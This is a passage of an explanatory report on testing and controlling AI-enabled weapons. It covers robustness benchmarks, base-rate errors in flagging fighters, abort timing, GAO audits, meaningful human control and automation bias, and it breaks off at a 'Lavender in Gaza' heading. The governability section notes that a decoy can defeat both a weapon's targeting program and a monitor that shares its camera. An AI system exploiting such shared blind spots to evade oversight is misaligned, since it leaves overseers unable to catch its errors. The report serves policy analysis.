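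The classifier was a general-purpose model with no special training for this task. The researchers wanted a faster way to find out why classifiers fail, not to build the best one, since nobody can test every possible picture. In their method, a second AI model groups the test images by their surroundings and describes each group, so that testers might learn that a classifier struggles in snow without reviewing every wrong answer by hand. In photographs of dogs, the method could pick out the defects the team had deliberately added. Its descriptions of the military images overlapped, and the team concluded that the method was not ready to automate the job fully.

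Another way to test robustness is to worsen conditions gradually. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered increasing portions of pictures of 18 classes of military vehicle with bars, simulated rain and simulated snow, and scored classifiers over the whole range. Unlike a single average, such a test can show how much of a tank must be hidden before the software becomes untrustworthy.

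In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for software that spots landmines lying on the surface, the detectors ranked differently on unfamiliar ground than on familiar ground. Larger versions didn't consistently hold up better. A ministry that compares suppliers on one test range may therefore buy the wrong system for the ground where it will be used.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant of these studies for drones. Researchers from several European institutes and defence companies tested eight families of detection software on 3,316 frames from 80 videos. They had recorded the videos at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway, partly in snow. The videos had never been published, so none of the models could have been trained on them, and all the models had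 been trained on civilian pictures.

The best model scored 29.3% on average precision, a measure that rises when a detector finds more of the people and vehicles in a picture and falls when it raises more false alarms. This does not mean the model was right 29.3% of the time. The models did best on people who appeared large in the frame. On small objects seen from the air, which a searching drone often has to detect, no model reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

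These figures probably understate how well armed forces' own systems perform. The researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial, and a system with that training should do better, though armies seldom publish how much better. Some of the low scores also came from harmless errors, such as drawing a box around a tank but leaving out its gun barrel. But the task was easier than targeting, because the models only had to find people and vehicles and didn't have to distinguish a bus from a tank.

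The study also tested each model after further training on civilian drone footage. One of the strongest models improved from 18.7% to 25.8% on views from the air but fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on views from the ground. An army that tested such an update only on its drones would not notice that the update had made the same software worse on its vehicles.

The directive deals with this by requiring new tests after changes, to make sure that critical safety features still work. Some changes may require repeating operational testing for the whole weapon. This is a heavy burden for software that changes often, because testers have to start the 3,000 trials again unless they can show that an update did not affect the relevant behaviour.

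Enemy deception is harder to allow for than weather, because an enemy looks for the cases in which the software fails and creates them on purpose. A particular pattern of wood and hot metal might fool a munition once in 1,000 ordinary flights. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it in every field, and the failure rate from the tests then no longer predicts much about failures in combat. Testers can partly anticipate this by having a team attack the system, as the directive's rule on adaptive adversaries implies, but they can't try tricks that nobody has invented yet.

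### When 95% accuracy means that most of the flags are wrong

Software can also become more dangerous in a new place, even if its accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a program observes 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom are fighters, and flags those it classifies as fighters. It correctly classifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of everyone else.

| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
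| Fighters | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Others | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 people flagged, 19 (28%) are fighters and the other 49 are civilians flagged by mistake. The program misclassifies only one person in twenty, but civilians outnumber fighters by so much that most of the people it flags are civilians.

If half of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same program would flag 475 fighters and 25 others, and 95% of its flags would be correct. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy in both cases. A commander needs to know what share of the flagged people are fighters. That depends on how many fighters are in the area, which usually nobody knows.

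A flag raises the chance that a given person is a fighter from 2% to 28%, which may be a good reason to watch them for longer but would be a terrible reason to shoot them. For 95% of its flags to be correct while still catching 19 of the town's 20 fighters, the program could wrongly flag only one of the 980 other people. It would have to be right about those people 99.9% of the time.

If a second check were also 95% accurate and independent of the first, it would keep about 18 of the fighters and two or three of the others, so nearly nine flags in ten would be correct. But a second program that learned from the same pictures may make the same mistakes, and people who check a machine's output often accept its errors.

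### Governability as an engineering requirement

Tests will never find every fault, so the department's governability principle also requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Engineers have to turn that requirement into something they can build and measure.

Detection is the harder part. With a position sensor and a clock, a munition can easily detect that it has left its permitted area or exceeded its time limit. It can't easily detect that it has misidentified a tractor as a launcher, because if it could distinguish the two, it would not have attacked. Catching that mistake requires information from another source, such as a second type of sensor or a person watching the video.

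Milo Medin of the Defense Innovation Board described one solution, a separate monitoring processor. If the main program makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of 1,000 attacks and the monitor catches nine in ten of those mistakes, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000. But if the monitor uses the same camera as the program, a decoy that fools one may fool the other, and the improvement could disappear.

The operator must also be able to stop the weapon in time. The directive describes operator-supervised weapons as ones that an operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a munition takes four seconds to dive onto its target, and the operator needs three seconds to spot a mistake and another two to react and send the signal, the signal arrives too late even if the abort button works perfectly. A proper test therefore times the whole sequence, with ordinary soldiers who don't know when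 the fault will appear.

Jamming can block the abort signal, so the weapon needs a safe default. The directive lets a weapon that can't finish within its limits either break off or request operator input, but without a link it can only break off. An enemy who learned to imitate the abort signal could also disable every munition in the air, so the directive requires protection against tampering and cyber-attack.

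### Reliable weapons that hit the wrong things

A reliable weapon can still be unlawful. An army might program a munition to attack any vehicle with a satellite dish on its roof, because enemy commanders use such vehicles. Even if the munition did this 9,999 times out of 10,000, some of the vehicles it attacked would belong to ambulance services, aid agencies and television crews.

The munition meets the White House's definition of reliability because it performs as required, and it would probably pass the 3,000 trials. The fault is in the requirement, so another year of testing against the same requirement would not reveal it. A more reliable munition would hit more of the ambulances.

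An unguided artillery shell often lands well away from its target, but a commander may lawfully fire one at a tank in an empty desert. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the target, the surroundings and what the attacker knew, as well as on how well the weapon works.

The directive therefore requires lawyers to review each weapon separately from the testers. The two jobs overlap because the department counts civilian harm beyond what the law of war allows as a type of unintended engagement. So a weapon that hits the right target but kills far too many bystanders has failed by the directive's standard. The satellite-dish munition wouldn't fail that standard if its users meant to attack every vehicle with a dish, so somebody would have to object to the order.

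### How far the Pentagon has carried out its principles

The best public evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, October 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan for putting its AI principles into practice, with 64 tasks such as developing tools and processes. By April 2026, 29 of them were incomplete, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

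The department had finished more than half of the plan in four years, but it may struggle to finish the rest because few people are working on it. The division responsible for the plan had permission to hire ten people, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reported that officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. The council in which the armed services discuss such work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

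GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI, such as target recognition. Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and four said that their offices had not identified the operational risks. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

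GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent a department that had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. But the answers on monitoring are still worrying. The reliability principle calls for testing throughout a system's life, and an office that doesn't monitor a system's output may not notice when a change in weather or enemy tactics makes the system perform worse. Another problem, according to an Air Force respondent, is that suppliers don't reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models. Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on have to guess where it is likely to fail.

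The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the shortage of staff. But its priority is speed. In its January 2026 strategy, it called for an "AI first" force and set new deadlines for AI development. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI needn't conflict with speed, because it "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This is right about reliability, since soldiers want weapons that work, but less obviously right about lawfulness, as the satellite-dish munition shows.

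The White House's June memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It also called for plans for an AI test range, if money is available.

### The shrinking of the independent testing office

The armed services run most tests of their own weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check the services' testing, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions and judges whether the weapons on its oversight list have met those standards.

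In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. The order left 30 of its 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of which had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggest that staffing had partly recovered by January 2026, with posts totalling 45.

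The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to cover, sometimes in areas they knew little about, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

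New weapons that use AI may be especially likely to escape the office's oversight, because the Pentagon wants to buy them quickly. Its fast-track purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of these programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this route. Staff told GAO that the armed services might use the fast track to avoid some tests. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic tests of an autonomous weapon bought this way, but the service that wants the weapon may be the only one judging the results.

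By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, the Democrats who wrote the letter, were demanding an explanation. The removal makes it harder for the public to find out how well weapons perform, including those that use AI.

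It isn't clear that weapons have become less safe. Former officials told Defense One in 2025 that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*). The services still have their own testers, and GAO described a higher risk but no weapon that had failed because of the cuts. But a service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has reasons to interpret its test results favorably. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials raised concerns about losing the office's independent check, but accepted that the cuts could get weapons to troops sooner.

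### Slow testing also costs lives

Getting weapons to troops sooner can save lives. For example, a base might face 20 drone attacks a month with defences that stop half of them, when a new automatic gun would stop 80%. If testing delays the gun by six months, the base faces 120 attacks in that time. The old defences let 60 drones through, whereas the gun would have let through 24. The delay therefore lets 36 more drones hit the base, and some of them will kill people.

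The same argument can apply to civilians. If a new munition could tell launchers from tractors better than tired pilots can, each extra month of testing would mean another month of the pilots' mistakes. The White House memorandum similarly predicts that AI will allow precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians".

The case for skipping tests relies on the 80% figure, which only realistic tests or combat can provide. If the gun stops only 40% of drones, rushing it to the base makes things worse. Combat can replace tests in some cases. An army can send a few guns to the base, keep the old defences running beside them and record what happens. This works well when a failure means that a drone gets through, because the base is no worse off than before. It is much harder to justify for a munition that picks out vehicles near a town, because its mistakes would harm civilians who never agreed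 to the experiment.

Much of the delay may also be avoidable without cutting tests. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers while the services are still planning how to buy a weapon, testing in repeated short rounds, and making more use of detailed computer models of the weapon. A fault in the recognition software is cheaper to fix during planning than after production starts. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had addressed none of them by August 2026.

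## Meaningful human control and how it differs from human judgement

Testing can show how often a weapon does what its users want. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also ask whether anyone is in charge of the attack, and since 2013 they have called for "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "human judgment". Applying the two standards often gives the same answer, but they give different answers when a person makes a careful decision and then can no longer change it.

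### What Article 36 wanted to exclude

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in its 2011 doctrine, the ministry had written that letting a drone fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, was "only a small technical step". It considered this "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the law-of-war rules. The month after Lord Astor's promise, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) urged the government to resolve the ambiguity by committing to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

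The group set three minimum requirements. Operators and planners must have information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why the system suggested a particular object. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group considered setting a mission's parameters "clearly not sufficient", because nobody would send out a weapon without setting some. Nine years later the British defence ministry adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" and decided that setting parameters could be enough.

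An "individual attack" may include several objects, such as the tanks in a column. But according to the group, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Article 36 (2016) later warned that armies might interpret "an attack" more and more broadly, until the legal judgement behind each strike meant very little.

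Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for UN delegates, described two arrangements that nobody should accept as meaningful control. One is a weapon that roams freely and kills people without reporting back. The other is an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, with no other information. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) started from much the same two cases.

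Many existing weapons fall between these extremes. The SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, searches a patch of ground and attacks the first object that matches its programmed signature, such as the heat of a tank's engine. A tractor or school bus might match too. The commander positions the search area shortly before firing and has no further control over what the shell hits. Article 36 did not condemn such shells outright, arguing that a commander can find out what else is in the area if it is small and the time short. But it feared that better sensors would be used to justify searching wider areas for longer.

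Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate. Use of the term "meaningful human control" grew faster than agreement on what it means.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give engineers a definition of meaningful human control they could design for. They started from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions and derived two conditions, tracking and tracing, that a system must meet to be under such control.

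Tracking means that the system is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher but would call off the attack if children were nearby. A munition tracks that reason if it attacks when no children are nearby and would not attack if they were. If it would attack either way, it fails the condition even when no children are nearby.

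A system can also get the right answers by relying on irrelevant features. The philosophers describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A munition that learned to recognise the mud around parked launchers could likewise pass its tests and then attack a tractor parked in mud.

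Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system meets two requirements. They must understand, or be able to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and they must understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a munition's programmers know its weaknesses but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the munition can do. No single person meets both requirements, so the munition is outside meaningful human control.

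Neither condition requires anyone to be close to the attack in time or space. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander who can't recall a munition may be responsible for launching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore rejected the view that someone must always decide close to the moment of attack. However, they doubted that the weapons of 2018 could respond to a commander's reasons in a chaotic place, or that commanders had enough training to understand those weapons.

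Control doesn't make an attack right, either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to break the law is in control of the weapon, which is why the commander is to blame.

The main difficulty is deciding which reasons are "relevant". If they are the reasons of an officer who doesn't care about bystanders, a munition that doesn't respond to the presence of children can still meet the tracking condition. The philosophers accept that people may agree on this condition but disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it, because they disagree about which reasons matter. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding faults in a design than for settling which weapons to allow.

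### Limits on targets, place, duration and supervision

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) took a more practical approach in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report for SIPRI and the ICRC. They began by noting that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. In their account, human control has to reduce that uncertainty or compensate for it. Judgement is part of this control, because users must exercise "judgement and intent" in each attack as well as have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where they use it.

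The report groups the practical measures into three types:

- **Limits on the weapon:** what types of target it may attack, how far it may travel, how long it may search, what munitions it carries, and when it must shut itself down.
- **Control over the surroundings:** keeping civilians out with barriers, warnings or exclusion zones.
- **Supervision:** letting a person watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

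Most situations need all three, but more of one can partly make up for less of another. If an enemy is likely to jam the radio link, the limits on targets have to be stricter. A munition without a video link that searches a valley for launchers would need a target description that doesn't fit farm vehicles, a short search time, and a commander who knows who lives there.

The report is stricter about weapons that target people. A soldier may surrender at any moment, so limits on the weapon and its surroundings are unlikely to be enough, and some supervision will probably always be necessary. An army might do without supervision in a few narrow cases when the target is equipment. Boulanin and colleagues also insist that decisions made earlier, such as during design, can't replace control at the point of use. That conflicts with Israel's view that judgement during design and testing already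 meets the need.

Good supervision takes a lot of people. The report cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate uncrewed vehicles safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

Each drone with one payload, such as a weapon, needs two people, plus one safety officer for the whole group, so a single drone needs three people and a swarm of 20 needs 41. Armies are unlikely to accept this ratio, because they want swarms partly so that a few operators can direct many drones. The ICRC (2019) specified that a supervisor needs enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. It added that supervision is "not a panacea", partly because people tend to trust machines too much.

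### Grading the operator's part

A useful refinement is to grade how much of the choice of target is left to a person. Boulanin and colleagues adapt a scale by Daniele Amoroso and others with four levels:

1. A person deliberates about the target before every use of force.
2. The system lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The system selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
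4. The system selects and attacks unless a person stops it.

The scale is clearer than the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", but it measures who acts, not how well they do it. At levels 2 and 3, the person may accept whatever the software proposes. Boulanin and colleagues call such systems autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

*Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, separates the problem of ensuring the quality of human involvement from that of giving operators "exclusive control privileges". A definition of meaningful human control has to solve both. An operator who approves strike requests without reading them has exclusive control, but their involvement is meaningless. If a drone requests approval and attacks anyway after ten seconds of silence, even an excellent operator lacks exclusive control.

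### The case for judgement and the case for control

The United States called the emphasis on human control a "misplaced focus" in its 2018 paper for UN delegates. It argued that the focus should be on ensuring that force carries out the intentions of commanders and operators, which automation can help with. Gunners steered early anti-tank missiles, such as the Soviet Sagger, with a joystick all the way to the target, and a gunner who flinched under fire could miss. A modern Javelin missile homes in on the tank its operator has picked. The operator has less control over the missile but is more likely to hit the tank and nothing else. The United States (2019) also argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties.

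The United States is right that operators cannot always steer a weapon in flight, but Article 36 never called for that. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people had started dropping "over individual attacks" from the group's phrase, which left it unclear whether they meant control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. The Javelin operator has little control over the missile in flight but a great deal over the attack. The United States even argued in the same paper that "smart" weapons have increased states' control over the use of force, which is close to what Article 36 meant by control.

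Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) accepted that "human control" and "human judgement" seem to aim at the same idea. It preferred "control" because that is more likely to give people "the power to reverse a machine's decision on a particular attack". A commander may make an excellent judgement about attacking a launcher, but half an hour later a bus full of evacuees may have stopped beside it. US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, addresses this by limiting the time and area of the attack to match what the commander intended. That is a good answer for a search lasting two minutes but a much weaker one for a search lasting a day, and the directive sets no maximum duration.

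In its 2023 review of the directive, Human Rights Watch defined control as covering both "the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to prevent harm. It also found that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control" from the text, including one about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised people, such as hackers. A Pentagon official said the deletion was for "technical accuracy" and that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. Few people would find the word confusing in a sentence about hackers, so the deletion suggests the department was keen to avoid it.

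The two sides also disagree about responsibility. The United States argues that machines are not "intervening moral agents", so people remain responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever weapon they choose. Human Rights Watch replies that it would be hard to convict someone for an attack that a weapon carried out independently. Commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' acts only if they could have prevented or punished them, and nobody can punish a machine.

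According to the United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), accidental harm to civilians from a malfunction is not in itself a violation of the law of war. So if a well-tested munition mistakes a school bus for a launcher, the commander is responsible for a decision to launch that may have been lawful, and perhaps nobody is guilty of killing the passengers. Human Rights Watch was too optimistic in expecting meaningful human control to ensure that someone could be punished for unlawful acts. The crew that hit the train at Grdelica had aimed both bombs themselves, and the tribunal's committee still recommended no investigation. Human control does at least let investigators ask what a particular person saw and could have done.

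The United States also argued that existing weapons treaties don't seek to increase human control "as such", and that new technology would soon make detailed standards obsolete. Human Rights Watch found some precedents. A 1907 convention requires unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. These rules cover particular weapons and don't set a general standard. Still, the one-hour limit applies to any mechanism, so a rule on control needn't become obsolete when the technology changes.

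### Four test cases

| Case | Human judgement | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| A guided missile flies to a tank that its operator chose | Yes | Yes, if the flight is short |
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down missiles | Yes, when the crew switches it on | Yes, if strict limits can replace intervention |
| A homing drone loses its radio link after its operator chose the target | Yes | Doubtful, and no if someone must be able to intervene |
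| An operator approves every strike unread | Little or none | No |

Suppose an operator looks at a tank, checks what is around it and fires a guided missile. That satisfies the American requirement for human judgement, and it meets Article 36's 2013 requirements if the operator had enough information and is accountable. The group's 2016 list adds "a potential for timely intervention", which a missile that nobody can redirect doesn't offer. Taken literally, this would also rule out bullets. It makes more sense to require the power to intervene only when the situation has enough time to change. It usually doesn't while a missile flies for several seconds, but it does while a cruise missile flies for an hour towards a bridge. An operator who can't divert the cruise missile has judged the attack without fully controlling it.

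Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile five kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second. It will hit the ship in about 17 seconds, and there may be four others behind it. The crew can't assess each one, so the important human decision is to switch on the gun's automatic mode. For the United States, making that decision can be an appropriate level of human judgement. Boulanin and colleagues would compensate for the weak supervision with stricter limits on the gun and its surroundings. For example, the gun might fire only at objects with the speed and path of a missile, and only in waters where the navy has warned civilian aircraft to stay away.

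The power to reverse a particular decision, which Human Rights Watch describes, hardly exists here. A sailor could switch off the gun but would rarely have time to save an aircraft misidentified as a missile. The gun therefore satisfies the demand for control only if limits set in advance can replace intervention. The same gun would be much harder to justify in a busy harbour. Article 36 acknowledged in 2013 that navies already used such guns and that people who defended their use relied on limits of this kind, but it complained that Britain had not explained how to set them.

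An operator watching a video feed selects a military truck three kilometres away. The drone needs 100 seconds to get there. Ten seconds into the flight, jamming cuts the link. During the remaining 90 seconds, an ambulance parks beside the truck, and the drone hits both.

This is the clearest case of an attack that satisfies the requirement for human judgement but not the one for meaningful human control. The operator exercised judgement, and the American definitions still treat the drone as semi-autonomous because a person selected the truck. The attack fails Article 36's 2016 test because nobody could intervene, although there would have been time.

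The drone and the guided missile behave in the same way once they are flying without operator control, but they differ in the length of the flight and in what the operator expected. A missile operator knows that the decision is final and should check the surroundings accordingly. A drone operator may choose less carefully, expecting to be able to call off the attack. If jamming is likely, the drone operator should treat the choice as final too.

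Boulanin and colleagues would also want the army to plan for jamming, for example with narrower limits on targets and a fail-safe. A fail-safe that makes the drone break off its attack whenever it loses contact would protect the ambulance, but the enemy could then use jammers to protect every truck. Armies in a war with heavy jamming are therefore unlikely to accept such a fail-safe.

The United States argued that control isn't enough because an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve everything may still have "meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system". Five years earlier, Article 36 had used nearly the same example to show what meaningful control is not. The operator has meaningful control only if "control" means having a hand on the button, which is the meaning the word "meaningful" was supposed to exclude.

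The attack might still count as controlled under the tracking and tracing conditions, despite the operator's inattention, if the commander understood the system thoroughly and it reliably followed the commander's reasons. Campaigners would object that such a system is really an autonomous weapon whose operator only watches. But the philosophers' account at least gives investigators a reason to look beyond the person who pressed the button.

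In the campaigners' sense, then, none of the four cases shows control without judgement. The jammed drone shows judgement without control.

### Are "meaningful" and "appropriate" useful or empty?

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit "meaningful human control" with a "constructive ambiguity" that lets diplomats discuss it without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. Article 36 itself later described the term as a "placeholder". In a passage quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre, the group also accepted that "appropriate" and "human judgement" may refer to the same or similar concepts.

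Flexible wording can also suit different situations. If a rule required operators to have at least a minute to consider each target, the ship in the second case would be sunk, and a minute might still be too short for a strike on a block of flats. The law of war relies on similar words, such as "excessive" and "feasible", and armed forces manage to apply them.

The opposing view is that anyone can endorse such phrases without changing what they do. Britain uses "meaningful human control" for a policy that it can satisfy by setting parameters, though the people who coined the phrase had said that alone was insufficient. The United States complains that "human control" is open to "divergent interpretations", but so is "appropriate", which Directive 3000.09 doesn't define.

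The comparison with "excessive" helps the critics. Judges, prosecutors and military lawyers have given that word some content by arguing in public about real attacks, such as the air strike on the fuel tankers. The Pentagon applies "appropriate" to its weapons mostly in private, and "meaningful" has no comparable body of cases.

"Meaningful" is still more specific than "appropriate". The people who coined "meaningful human control" named two arrangements that it rules out, and later writers have listed what to check in others. The United States has described an operator who exercises almost no judgement, but didn't state that this level would be inappropriate. Supporters of meaningful human control have yet to settle whether a person must always be able to intervene, or whether tight enough limits on the target, area and time can replace that ability. The answer determines whether an army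 may use a drone whose link to its operator is jammed.

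## Human judgement when software recommends the targets

An army can require a person to order every attack and still leave that person little to judge. Suppose software recommends a building as a target, and an officer accepts after ten seconds and orders a cruise missile strike. Neither the software nor the missile needs the senior review under Directive 3000.09, as long as the software isn't part of a weapon.

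In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for the German think tank cep, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that such oversight meets a human-in-the-loop rule in name only. They say that opaque software, the incentives people work under and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) all undermine it.

In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee tried to bring this software under the directive. Its version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change".

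### From sensor data to a target list

Armed forces publish few details of these systems, but in general terms they work like this:

1. The system collects satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and records of known sites.
2. Recognition programs search this material and give each find a label, a location and a confidence score.
3. The system matches finds to older records, for example linking a photograph of a building to a database entry that lists it as a barracks.
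4. It keeps the finds that score above a threshold and ranks them.
5. It assembles a file on each one, which may include a suggested weapon and an estimate of civilian harm.
6. Analysts, lawyers and a commander check the file and approve or reject the attack.

When the targets are people, step 2 may rely on their habits. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that flag a person whose daily behaviour resembles that of known suspects.

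A person formally approves the attack only at step 6, but people have shaped all the earlier steps. Someone chose the threshold, perhaps months before, and someone entered the building in the database. If the system examines 50,000 objects and passes on 1,000, the officer can reject any of the 1,000 but never sees the other 49,000. If someone then lowers the threshold so that 2,000 pass, the number of enemy rocket launchers stays the same, but the reviewers have half as long for each file. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such design choices can lead to harm without any error by the operator, who may become a "passive approver".

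The same software could also give people more time to think, because it spares analysts from sifting raw intelligence. If preparing a file takes 20 minutes instead of three hours, a headquarters can spend the saved time on checking or prepare nine times as many files. The rules on autonomous weapons leave that choice to the headquarters.

Human reviewers can usefully spend time considering whether a lawful strike is a good idea. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should (Summers, 2026, *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*). For example, bombing a compound in a crowded district to kill a senior enemy commander may be lawful but still anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, or lead local people to stop supplying intelligence. Software can rank the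 compound by the commander's importance, but no fixed rule can determine whether the force should strike it.

### Why people accept a machine's advice

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

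According to the British defence ministry's accident summary, the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The ministry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But a crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar has good reason not to wait.

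Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment on how readily people defer to such advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures with some or all of the aircraft's features hidden. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each.

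In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Some of that advice agreed with their first answer, so the rate was probably higher when the advice contradicted them. The table shows the estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from an AI, by background in the subject.

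| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with some background in AI relied on it most, and those with the most background relied on it less. People who got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. A well-tested human adviser changed more minds than a well-tested AI, so some of this reliance comes from trust in advice generally, not in machines.

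Changing an answer on the advice of a tested system could be reasonable, because the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing. Some people used the AI's corrections well. Among those who had done badly in practice, accuracy was about 50% for people with little background in AI and nearly 70% for those with the most.

The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and nobody died if they were wrong. Professional analysts have more training, but they may also work with software that has been right for weeks, which could make its next suggestion harder to doubt.

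### Lavender in Gaza

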